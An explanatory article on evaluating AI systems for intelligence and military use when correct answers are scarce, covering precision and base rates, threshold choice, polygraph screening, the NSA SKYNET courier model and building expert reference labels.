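# Testing and deploying AI in national security when correct answers are scarce

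## Why correct answers are scarce in national security work

Militaries and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite images and intercepted messages, translate foreign documents, draft reports, forecast events and suggest courses of action. The volume of material is a large part of the reason. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND Corporation study, quotes a 2017 estimate by the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. He said that it would take eight million analysts to go through the next twenty years of commercial satellite images by hand.

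An agency that wants to rely on an AI system first needs evidence that it works. Testers usually run the system on cases whose answers they already know and count its mistakes. This requires *ground truth*, the facts against which an output can be marked right or wrong. Commercial developers often have plenty of it. In an example from Ish and colleagues, Netflix could compare its recommendations with data on which subscribers stay, and calculate how much a better algorithm earns.

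Correct answers are even harder for intelligence agencies to get, because much of their work concerns things that other people are trying to hide. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, points out in *AI and expertise* that a policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner cannot observe an enemy's missile systems first-hand. Testers who lack the correct answer use a *reference answer*, such as a label that several experts agree on. This is the best available substitute for ground truth, but it may be wrong.

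### What the systems do, and how to check them

Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, is the best-known American system for detecting objects in imagery. It finds and identifies objects in images and video, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In *National Security Space Programs*, testimony to a House subcommittee, NGA's deputy director put its active users at over 30,000 and its detections in the millions (Markham, 2026). Military commands report that it has cut the time needed to find an object by as much as 80 percent in some cases. These figures measure use and speed, and Markham gave no error rate. Calculating one requires comparing the detections with what expert analysts see in the same images or, better, with an independent source such as a photograph taken on the ground. Testers can check signal detection in much the same way, by transmitting a known signal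 and seeing whether the system picks it up.

Translation is easier to check, since a fluent second reader can compare the output with the original. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists translation among the areas covered by some 300 AI projects at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). But an analyst who needs the translation usually cannot read the original, and so will struggle to notice mistakes.

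Record triage means sorting a large amount of material so that people read the most promising items first. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI for this kind of sorting. Analysts can read the items the system ranked highest and judge whether they were worth reading. To learn what it wrongly ranked low, they also have to read a sample of the low-ranked items. Even then, they are judging how useful an item is to an analyst, which Ish and colleagues treat as a proxy for its real contribution to national security.

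The CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). A reviewer can trace each factual sentence in such a draft to its source and check whether the source supports it, but often can't check whether the main judgment is true, such as that a foreign leader intends to negotiate. That judgment can be wrong even when every factual sentence is supported.

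Ish and colleagues describe several programmes run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research funding agency, to forecast political crises, disease outbreaks and terrorist activity. Such forecasts can be checked against what happens, but only if the question is precise enough to have an answer and there is a date by which somebody will know it. Checking also requires many forecasts, because if a system gives an event a 70 percent chance and the event does not happen, that single result is very little evidence of how well the system forecasts.

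Decision support is probably the hardest case. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) describes military platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, that help staff analyse threats, develop targets and plan operations. Commanders see how the chosen plan turned out but never how the rejected plans would have. Testers can still ask experienced planners to judge the proposals, and they can check the inputs. For example, they can check whether a map is out of date without knowing whether a strike based on it was wise. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) covers a letter in which three US senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The material the senators released does not independently establish that failure.

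### How ground truth goes missing

Sometimes the answer exists but the tester isn't allowed to see it. Agencies divide their secrets into compartments that only approved people can enter, so the team evaluating an image model may have no access to the human source who could confirm what stood at a site. Outside researchers have even less access. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. In Somalia, Airwars documented at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and at least 79 in the two years after. But strikes attributed to US forces also rose, from 64 to 153, and President Trump had recently designated part of the country an area of active hostilities. The Pentagon rarely discloses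 which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

Other answers become known only years later. An estimate that a government will have a working weapon within ten years may take the full ten years to check. Reviews of past work can also be slow. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 reports, after a presidential advisory board reviewed hundreds from the past decade. The board faulted the reports on analytic standards and political independence, so even this late review did not show whether events had borne them out.

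Some events rarely happen. Ish and colleagues use the example of a missile warning system at a military base that is seldom under attack. A year of records might contain thousands of hours of data without a single missile. Testers could use those records to study false alarms, but not to find out whether the system would detect a real missile.

Experts can also reach different answers from the same evidence. For example, US analytic standards require intelligence reports to be objective, but reasonable reviewers will disagree about whether a particular report is. Ish and colleagues suggest testing whether a system predicts the majority opinion at least as well as the average reviewer does. That is a workable minimum, but it measures agreement with the reviewers, who could be wrong.

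Adversaries also have good reason to hide real equipment and display fake equipment. Krohley warns that AI systems can now produce satellite images of military deployments that never took place. If one of these images gets into a test set labeled "genuine", a model that classifies it as genuine will be marked correct.

Acting on a warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right. One IARPA programme funded systems that give early warning of cyberattacks. Suppose such a system warns of an attack on a ministry's network, the defenders close the weak point, and nothing happens. The defenders may not know whether the attacker gave up or never existed. Ish and colleagues find the same problem in measuring the value of intelligence in general, which would require knowing how the world would have gone had policymakers chosen differently.

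Finally, analysts may investigate only the cases that a system flags. Ish and colleagues ask how to interpret a lack of supporting imagery if only a machine has processed most of the images. The images may contain no evidence, or the software may have missed it. Statistics drawn from such records suffer from *verification bias*, the distortion that arises when only some cases, usually flagged ones, are checked.

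The remedy depends on which of these problems a tester has. A security clearance can give the tester access to compartmented information. Analysts can find misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged images, though this takes time. If answers arrive late, the tester can wait for them, provided somebody kept the original forecast. Extra labelling cannot reveal what an attacker would have done if the defenders had left the network alone.

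### The basic measures

Many of these systems decide whether to flag each case. A case is *positive* if it truly has the feature of interest and *negative* if it does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Ish and colleagues imagine a tank detector that labels 72 of 100 test images correctly. To complete the example, suppose that 40 of the images contain a tank and that the results are as follows.

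| | Tank present (positive) | No tank (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 true positives | 18 false positives (false alarms) |
| **Not flagged** | 10 false negatives (misses) | 42 true negatives |

Five measures follow from the table:

- *Base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly positive: 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. It describes the world, or at least the test set, and has nothing to do with the quality of the detector.
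- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 30 out of 48, or 62.5 percent. An analyst who opens the flagged images experiences this number directly.
- *Recall* is the share of truly positive cases that get flagged: 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. The other 25 percent are misses.
- *False positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that get flagged: 18 out of 60, or 30 percent.
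- *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the system gets right: 30 plus 42 out of 100, or 72 percent.

Readers can easily confuse precision with recall, and the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. In this example, the false positive rate is 30 percent, while 37.5 percent of the flags are false. The gap becomes much wider when positives are rare. Precision uses only the top row of the table, so a team that investigates every flag can calculate it. Calculating recall also requires the number of misses, which are among the images that nobody opened.

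*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant attaches "80 percent" to each of 200 statements, about 160 of them should turn out to be true. If only 120 do, the assistant is overconfident at that level.

All of these numbers measure performance, which Ish and colleagues distinguish from effectiveness. Performance is how well a system does its narrowly defined task, and effectiveness is whether the system achieves its underlying purpose. For a self-driving car, recognising a stop sign is performance and stopping at it is effectiveness. A tank detector could have excellent recall and still be of little use if its flags reach the analyst after the tanks have left.

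### Developmental and operational tests

In defence, *test and evaluation* means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging that behaviour against stated criteria. It traditionally has two parts.

A *developmental test* takes place while engineers are still building the system, mostly in controlled conditions. It checks whether the system and its components meet their technical specifications, and the results guide further design work.

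In an *operational test*, the intended users work with the system in conditions close to real use. The test measures whether they can accomplish their mission with it.

The US Air Force has treated the testing and deployment of aircraft as separate phases, one after the other. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), concludes that this approach fails for AI because developers have to keep retraining and re-evaluating a model as conditions change. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also calls comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input.

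### Two cases

Two invented systems will serve as running examples.

Case A is a model that flags images for analysts. It is a much simplified relative of Maven, with a single yes-or-no output and a fixed monthly volume. The model processes 1,000,000 images a month, of which 1,000 are important, a base rate of one in a thousand. Analysts normally open only the flagged images. The agency does not know the figure of 1,000 given here, and it cannot find it by counting flags, because the model flags some unimportant images and misses some important ones.

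Case B is an assistant built on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. An analyst gives it a folder of source reports, and it drafts an intelligence summary. One draft may contain dozens of factual statements, a few judgments about what they mean and some expressions of confidence, so the draft as a whole can't simply be marked right or wrong. A mistake can spread widely before anyone notices it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, prepared with AI, that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. Officials reportedly discovered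 the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). A ship's cargo can in principle be inspected, but many sentences in a Case B summary concern intentions, which can't be checked that way.

An agency validating either system starts by choosing a measure and building reference answers, then works out how much it can prove with a small number of labels. It adds tests that need no correct answer, finds ways to score written work, and tries the system with real operators. It decides on *fielding*, or putting the system into operational use, only after these steps. If it goes ahead, the agency releases the system in stages and monitors it for as long as it runs.

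## Choosing a measure, and where accuracy misleads

Accuracy is a poor guide to any system that looks for rare things, although it is the easiest measure to explain. In Case A, for example, only 1,000 of the 1,000,000 images each month are important. Suppose the model has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, both of which sound good.

Each month the model flags 900 of the 1,000 important images and misses the other 100. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 unimportant images, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Analysts therefore receive 10,890 flagged images, and precision is 8.3 percent. They open about eleven unimportant images for every important one.

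Out of a million images, the model correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 important ones and 989,010 of the unimportant ones, so its accuracy is 99.0 percent. A program that never flags anything is useless, but it misclassifies only the 1,000 important images, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent.

The general formula for precision is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

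precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Before the model classifies an image, the odds that the image is important are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, the ratio of recall to the false positive rate in this example, which raises them to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A flag is strong evidence, but most flags are still false because the odds started out so low.

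Raising recall to 100 percent, so that the model caught every important image, would increase precision only to 9.1 percent. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, with recall still at 90 percent, would increase it to 47 percent.

The same arithmetic can make a model look much better in testing than in real use. Test sets often contain a much higher share of positives than the system will meet in practice, since testers need positives to measure recall. On a set of 500 important and 500 unimportant images, this model would flag 450 of the important ones and 5 of the others, a precision of 98.9 percent. If the test images resemble the real ones, recall and the false positive rate carry over to real use, but the agency has to recalculate precision and accuracy with the real base rate. It doesn't know that rate, so it should try several. Precision would be 4.3 percent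 with 500 important images a month and 15.3 percent with 2,000.

The Case A model still helps analysts. If they open the 10,890 images it flags, they find 900 important ones, compared with about 11 if they opened the same number at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how many images they have time to open.

### RAND's model of reading time

Ish and colleagues judge an AI system by how well it supports the next step in intelligence work. They sort systems into four roles, according to what people do with the output:

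- Evaluation support systems grade intelligence reports, or track whether an agency is covering its priorities.
- Automated analysis systems transform data without human supervision, for example by transcribing, translating or summarising it. Case B belongs here.
- Information prioritisation systems direct analysts to the items most worth reading. Case A belongs here, and so do most warning systems.
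- Collection support systems help decide what to collect next, for example by using intercepted signals to point a camera.

One product can fill several roles, and each role needs its own measure. The harm from an error is easier to trace in some roles than in others. A bad summary does harm when people believe it and act on it. This harm is so hard to measure that Ish and colleagues instead use the standards that agencies already apply to human analysts. A prioritisation system is easier to assess because its false alarms take up analysts' time, which can be counted.

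The harm from a missed report is harder to estimate, because a report the analyst never saw might have changed nothing or might have changed a president's mind. The RAND model avoids this problem by holding the analyst's reading time fixed and calculating how many useful items the analyst finds in that time.

In the model, the system marks each incoming item as useful or not useful. The analyst opens flagged items first, in random order, and turns to unflagged items only when the flagged ones run out. That gives two cases:

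- If there are more flags than the analyst can read, the number of useful items found is the number read times the precision.
- If the analyst can read every flagged item, the number found is all the true positives, plus a small yield from the unflagged items read in the remaining time. That yield is the number of unflagged items read times the share of them that are useful.

Ish and colleagues illustrate this with an invented analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and has time to look at 100. Unaided, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. With a system that has 98 percent accuracy and 62 percent recall, the analyst finds three a day, but with one that has 99 percent accuracy and 10 percent recall, only one a day.

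The less accurate system helps the analyst more because it has higher precision, meaning that more of the images it flags are useful. The 98 percent system flags about 206 images, of which 6.2 are useful on average, so about 3 percent of the images the analyst opens are useful. The 99 percent system flags about 101, of which one is useful, or about 1 percent. Its accuracy is higher only because it correctly leaves out about a hundred more useless images, which the analyst had no time to open anyway.

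The best system can also depend on the number of readers. Suppose the agency in Case A can choose between the model described above ("loose" in the table below) and a "strict" one with 60 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false positive rate. The strict model flags 1,599 images a month, of which 600 are important.

| Images analysts can open each month | Important images found, strict | Important images found, loose |
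|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 563 | 124 |
| 5,000 | 601 | 413 |
| 10,890 | 604 | 900 |

The strict model is better if analysts can open fewer than about 7,300 images a month, and the loose model is better if they can open more. An agency that bought the loose model and then cut its analyst staff could end up with the wrong model, even though the software had not changed.

The RAND model leaves a lot out, as Ish and colleagues acknowledge. Some useful reports matter far more than others, and an analyst can often guess at a glance which items to skip. Warnings may also arrive one at a time rather than in a daily batch. And the model covers only the next step in the process, so it leaves out later bottlenecks, such as a shortage of people to turn the extra images into reports. Fixing these gaps would change the exact numbers, but I see no reason to expect it would make reading capacity irrelevant.

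### Setting the threshold

The strict and loose models could be the same software on two settings. Many classifiers give each item a score and flag the item if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the important items but also produces more false alarms.

One way to choose the threshold is to compare the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that an image is important. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it unflagged risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

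*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag anything with more than a 1 in 31 (about 3.2 percent) chance of being important. This only works if the system's scores are calibrated probabilities.

Ish and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies can often put a number on the harm from each kind of error. In their example of a missile warning system, a false alarm disrupts a base's normal work and a miss can kill people, and there is no common unit for the two. But an agency choosing between two settings doesn't need exact numbers for the harm. In Case A, moving from the strict setting to the loose one avoids 300 misses and adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 30 false alarms for each miss avoided. Officials only have to decide whether finding one more important image is worth opening about 30 unimportant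 ones.

Every summary measure assumes how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Accuracy counts one miss as equal to one false alarm, so it favours the strict setting, by 99.86 percent to 98.99 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives correctly left unflagged, favours the loose setting, by 94.5 percent to 80.0 percent. At Case A's base rate, it counts one miss as equal to 999 false alarms. An agency that picks either measure because it is standard has decided, without noticing, how to weigh misses against false alarms.

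The other way to set the threshold is by how much analysts can read. Ish and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the system should flag exactly as many items as analysts can read. If it flags more, analysts choose at random from a pool that includes weaker candidates, and if it flags fewer, they spend their remaining time on unflagged items with no help from the system. In a demonstration with a text classifier, analysts who could read 40 percent of the items would find anywhere from 40 percent to nearly all of the useful ones, depending on the threshold. The classifier worked on pairs of questions from the website Quora, so those figures don't predict results on intelligence data.

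The threshold that best balances misses against false alarms may produce more flags than analysts can check. Suppose officials in Case A decide that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, which favours the loose setting, but analysts can open only 5,000 images a month. If they pick at random from the 10,890 flags, they find about 413 important images. If they start with the highest scores, they open the 1,599 images that pass the strict threshold, which include 600 important ones, and then 3,401 of the rest, which include at least 110 more if the scores are any better than chance. Sorting the queue by score therefore raises the total from 413 to about 710. About 190 important images a month remain among the 5,890 flags that analysts can't open, which is useful to know when considering a request for more analysts.

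When the cost rule produces fewer flags than analysts can read, RAND's capacity rule would lower the threshold to fill their time. That makes sense only if the analysts have no more useful work to do than reading the extra flags.

### Screening employees for spies

A false alarm in Case A wastes a minute or two of an analyst's time. False alarms do much more harm when the system flags people. The best-known calculation of this kind in national security is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests that focuses particularly on screening employees. The polygraph isn't AI, but the Council notes that its conclusions apply to any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy.

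The Council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. It worked out the results at two thresholds. The percentages in the last two rows follow from its counts.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
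|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The threshold with 99.5 percent accuracy lets eight of the ten spies through. Passing everyone without a test would be 99.9 percent accurate.

The same test can look useful in a criminal investigation, where perhaps half of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council gives the example of a somewhat weaker test, with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars. Someone who fails it has an 81 percent chance of being guilty if half of the suspects are guilty, but only a 0.4 percent chance of being a spy if one employee in 1,000 is a spy. Evidence that a tool works in investigations is therefore not a reason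 to use it to screen a whole workforce.

These calculations describe a hypothetical workforce, and the Council thought them too favourable to the polygraph. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and none measured the detection of real spies. In field studies, ground truth was scarce because researchers had trouble establishing who had actually lied.

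Medicine also uses imperfect screening tests, but people who screen positive usually get a more accurate follow-up test. The Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised agencies to use a failed screening test, if at all, only to trigger a detailed investigation. Congress had told the Department of Energy to take the review into account when it revamped its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Case A is in a much better position because an analyst can follow up a flag by opening the image. A precision of 8 percent can be acceptable when checking a flag is quick and harms nobody.

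### SKYNET

The same arithmetic applied on a much larger scale when the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile phone records. Its classified slides from June 2012, *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, describe the work and became public in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The NSA started with a handful of phones used by known couriers and looked for others with similar patterns, such as how often they travelled. It searched about 55 million "selectors" seen in Pakistan. A selector is an identifier such as a phone number, so this figure is not a count of people.

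The test used seven pairs of phone number and SIM card identity belonging to known couriers. The NSA team held out each pair in turn, trained the model on the other six and a random sample of Pakistani selectors, and checked whether the model could find the pair it had not seen. The team assumed that none of the 100,000 random selectors belonged to couriers. At a threshold where the model missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random selectors.

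The team then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent, but the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the held-out couriers are nearer the top of the list, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.008 percent would produce about 4,400 false alarms across 55 million selectors. The earlier rate of 0.18 percent would produce 99,000. The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were. If 100 of the selectors belonged to couriers, the better model would find 50 of them among about 4,450 flags, a precision of about 1 percent.

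Even the 4,400 figure is unreliable, because 0.008 percent of the 100,000 test selectors is only eight. The miss rate is less reliable still, because it rests on seven examples. According to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the algorithm itself good but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate. I think the unrepresentative data is the most serious problem. The seven examples came from couriers the NSA already knew about, so holding one out tests whether the model can find similar couriers, and the test would not have included a courier who had learned to use phones differently.

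The team also looked at the 500 selectors that the model scored highest out of all 55 million. Of these, 21 were already "tasked", or targeted by the NSA for collection, whereas random selection would have produced fewer than one. The slides present this as a sign that the work was on the right track. It is some evidence that the scores were better than chance, but a tasked selector may not belong to a courier, and the result doesn't show whether the other 479 were new discoveries or false alarms.

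One of the highest scorers was Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist whom the slides labelled a member of al-Qaeda. In The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), the security analyst Peter Bergen described him as a first-class journalist with good contacts. A reporter who travels to meet militants could easily have phone records like a courier's. Zaidan also appears to have had a terrorist watch list number before SKYNET flagged him. So even if the NSA counted him as a success, the model's result only matched an existing government file, and the slides give no evidence to support that file's contents.

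How much these errors mattered depends on how the NSA used the scores, which is still unclear. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise shared the concern about the small training set, but told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory and that human analysts made the final decisions, though he was guessing and said he at least hoped so. A second NSA presentation in The Intercept's *SKYNET* material offers some support, since it lists the courier models as one of several analytics, alongside signs such as frequent SIM swapping. Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that it had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a judge found that he had not plausibly linked SKYNET to such a list and called the claim "mere speculation", as Courthouse News reported. The ruling assessed the allegations in his complaint and did not establish how the NSA used the scores.

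If a high score led an analyst to spend ten minutes on a file, thousands of false alarms might be acceptable for the sake of finding a few couriers. Using the same model would be indefensible if a high score led to a strike with little further checking.

### Fixing the measures before the test

An agency should write down its measures before anyone sees a result, because a team with enough measures to choose from can usually find one that makes its system look good. Ish and colleagues recommend choosing them before the system is built, because engineers will optimise whatever measure they are given. Agencies have little existing work to borrow from. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that only about 2 percent of recent studies of AI benchmarks concerned defence, and most of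 those covered cyberattacks and biosecurity.

The following steps would work for most systems that flag cases:

1. Describe the intended use. State who receives the output, what they will do with it, how much of it they can read, and how they would do the job without the system. In Case A, the main measure might be the number of important images found when analysts open 5,000 a month, compared with the number they find now. CSIS recommends this kind of comparison, with and without AI, under the name "uplift study". Matching human error rates is a weaker standard than it sounds. Ish and colleagues give the example of software that grades every intelligence report for objectivity, where people used to grade only a sample. Even at the same error rate, more analysts would receive bad marks they didn't deserve.

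2. Decide what each error costs. Officials responsible for the mission should say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and engineers can then set the threshold. The National Research Council wanted elected officials or their designees to make this trade-off for polygraph screening, because it is a value judgment. Case B needs the same conversation about different errors, such as inventing a fact and leaving out an important one.

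3. Choose the subgroups that need their own results. A recall of 90 percent in Case A could mean that the model finds 784 of 800 important images taken in clear daylight, but only 116 of 200 taken in haze or poor light. That is 98 percent against 58 percent, and an adversary would soon learn to move equipment in bad weather. If officials can't say how much more one group matters than another, the safest rule is to set a minimum for each. Small groups will give uncertain figures, so the list should be short.

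4. Define the worst acceptable results. Averages hide both rare disasters and bad days. The agency might decide that missing a mobile missile launcher in a clear image fails the model, whatever its overall recall. It should also set a limit on daily volume. The loose setting produces about 363 flags a day on average, but a heavy snowfall that confuses the model could produce several times that, and analysts might start closing flags without looking at them.

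5. Decide how to count abstentions. A model that can answer "cannot tell" is often safer than one that has to guess, but abstaining on hard cases also makes its scores look better. Suppose the Case A model abstains on 50,000 cloudy images, 80 of them important, and finds 850 of the other 920. Its recall is 92 percent on the images it answered and 85 percent on all of them. The 85 percent is the right figure if nobody looks at the cloudy images. If analysts are supposed to look at them, those 50,000 images belong in the reading budget, which at 5,000 a month they would exceed ten times over.

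## Building reference answers from experts, past cases and synthetic data

Once an agency has chosen its measures, it needs cases with reference answers to score the system against. It can ask experts to label real cases, use old cases whose outcomes are now known, or create its own cases with answers it knows from the start. Each method can fail, and an agency that relies on only one may not notice the failure.

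### Expert labels

In Case A, the agency could ask imagery analysts to decide which images in a test set are important. The analysts first need written rules, because "important" is too vague to apply without them. One rule might be that any mobile missile launcher outside its usual base counts, even if it is half hidden under a net. The rules also have to specify whether a label describes what the image shows or what was really there. An inflatable launcher good enough to fool any analyst would be labelled a launcher under the first definition and a decoy under the second. The second is closer to what the agency wants to know, but labellers can apply it only if they have evidence from outside the image. A trial on about fifty images will usually expose gaps in the rules. The agency should fix them and discard the trial labels.

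At least two experts then label each image separately, before discussing it and without seeing the model's output. If they talk first, they may all adopt the most senior person's view, and the agency can no longer tell which images were hard. If they see the model's output first, they may go along with it, and the agency would then be grading the model against its own answers.

When two experts disagree, a third decides, ideally with extra evidence such as a later image of the same site. The third expert should also check a random sample of the images the first two agreed on, because people with the same training can make the same mistake.

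Experts also need an "undeterminable" option. Without it they will guess, and no one using the finished test set will be able to tell the guesses from firm labels. An agency that drops the undeterminable images without saying so makes its test easier. Suppose the experts mark 120 of 1,000 images as undeterminable, and the model matches their labels on 836 of the other 880. It scores 95 percent on the images that have an answer, but its score over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 83.6 to 95.6 percent, depending on how it did on the 120.

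Two experts will often agree by chance, especially if they both label almost everything unimportant. The usual correction is *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the experts would agree if each kept the same number of "important" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

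Suppose two experts label 1,000 images. Each marks 50 as important, but they have only 30 of those in common. They agree on those 30 and on the 930 that neither marked, so observed agreement is 96 percent. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. This is a much fairer summary than 96 percent because the experts agreed on only 30 of the 70 images that either marked as important.

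Kappa depends on the share of positives in the test set as well as on the experts. If each expert had marked half of the images as important, the same 96 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.92, so agencies should not compare kappas from test sets where that share is very different. A low kappa usually means that the rules are vague or that the images don't contain the answer, and hiring more labellers won't fix either problem. Even when kappa is high, which shows that the experts agree, inferring that they are accurate takes further assumptions.

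### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that each case has two possible answers, the reference is wrong 10 percent of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the model's. A model that is right 95 percent of the time will match the reference when both are right and also when both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The model is right 95 percent of the time but scores 86 percent because some labels are wrong. Even a perfect model would score only 90 percent. Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between models. A model that is right 99 percent of the time would score 89.2 percent, so its true lead of 4 points would appear as 3.2.

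If the agency knows the reference's error rate, it can correct the score by subtracting that rate and dividing the result by one minus twice the rate. Here that gives (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 95 percent. But the correction assumes that the model's errors are independent of the reference's, and they often aren't. An expert and a model may both mistake the same decoy for a real launcher, particularly if the model learned from labels from the same group of experts.

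| Model | Truly right | Score against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the experts' | 95% | 86% |
| Wrong only where the experts are also wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Exact copy of the experts, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The worst of these models gets the best score. The agency couldn't tell this from the labels, so it needs some answers based on a different kind of evidence, such as photographs taken on the ground. With even a few hundred such cases, it could roughly estimate the experts' error rate and check whether the model makes the same mistakes. These cases won't be typical, though, because agencies get ground photographs of some places much more easily than others.

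Small labelling errors do even more harm when positives are rare. Suppose experts label a full month of Case A images, recognising 95 percent of the important ones and wrongly marking only 0.5 percent of the rest as important. They would label 5,945 images as important, of which 950 would be correct and 4,995 wrong. A perfect model would match only the 950 correct labels, so its measured recall would be 16 percent. The agency can prevent most of this error by having a second expert check every positive label, which here means rechecking fewer than 6,000 of a million images.

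### How the reference can change the ranking

The way an agency combines its experts' labels can determine which system ranks first. In *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2016) tested this on four problems: finding outlines in photographs, fissures in drone images, landslides in satellite images and blood vessels in pictures of the eye. For each problem, they scored four detectors against several references built from the same annotations. One reference included everything any annotator had marked, another required half of the annotators to agree, and another required three-quarters.

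The detectors' ranking changed with the reference in three of the four problems. For the fissures, thirteen people each took two to three hours to mark one image of a landslide in the French Alps. All thirteen agreed on only about 0.7 percent of the pixels that any of them marked, and the experts' markings didn't stand out from the novices'. A trained classifier ranked first under most references, but a simpler filter beat it when the reference required three-quarters of the annotators to agree. That filter never ranked first when one person's labels were used alone. For the blood vessels, one detector ranked second, third or last depending on the reference.

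The ranking was the same every time for the landslides. All five annotators had experience mapping landslides, and their agreement with the majority view (kappa) ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.66 for the fissures.

Lampert and colleagues also found that majority voting tends to overstate how well detectors perform. It keeps the obvious features, which software also finds easily, and drops the faint ones. In Case A, a majority vote would discard a half-hidden launcher that only one analyst had spotted, and if a model found it, that detection would count as a false alarm.

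Marking pixels probably exaggerates the problem, because two people can agree that a fissure exists and still draw its edges differently. Analysts who label whole images should agree more often. The top detector also usually stayed first, partly because it was well ahead of the others. Still, scoring each model against both a loose reference and a strict one takes little work. If the same model wins both times, the agency can choose it without settling the disagreement over labels. Otherwise, it needs more labels or better evidence before choosing.

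An annotator who disagrees with the rest may be the only one who is right, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to drop them. Lampert and colleagues point to a better approach from other sciences, the Cooke method, in which experts answer some questions with known answers and those who do well are given more weight. An agency could do this by adding images of sites it has already inspected to the set that annotators label.

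### Past cases

Old cases can supply something closer to ground truth, because the agency has since learned what happened. For Case B, testers might pick a past crisis, collect the reports that analysts had on a particular date, ask the assistant to summarize them, and compare its judgments with later events. Using finished intelligence reports from the time as reference answers would be quicker but riskier, because those reports can be flawed. In 2026, the CIA's director ordered 19 finished reports retracted or revised.

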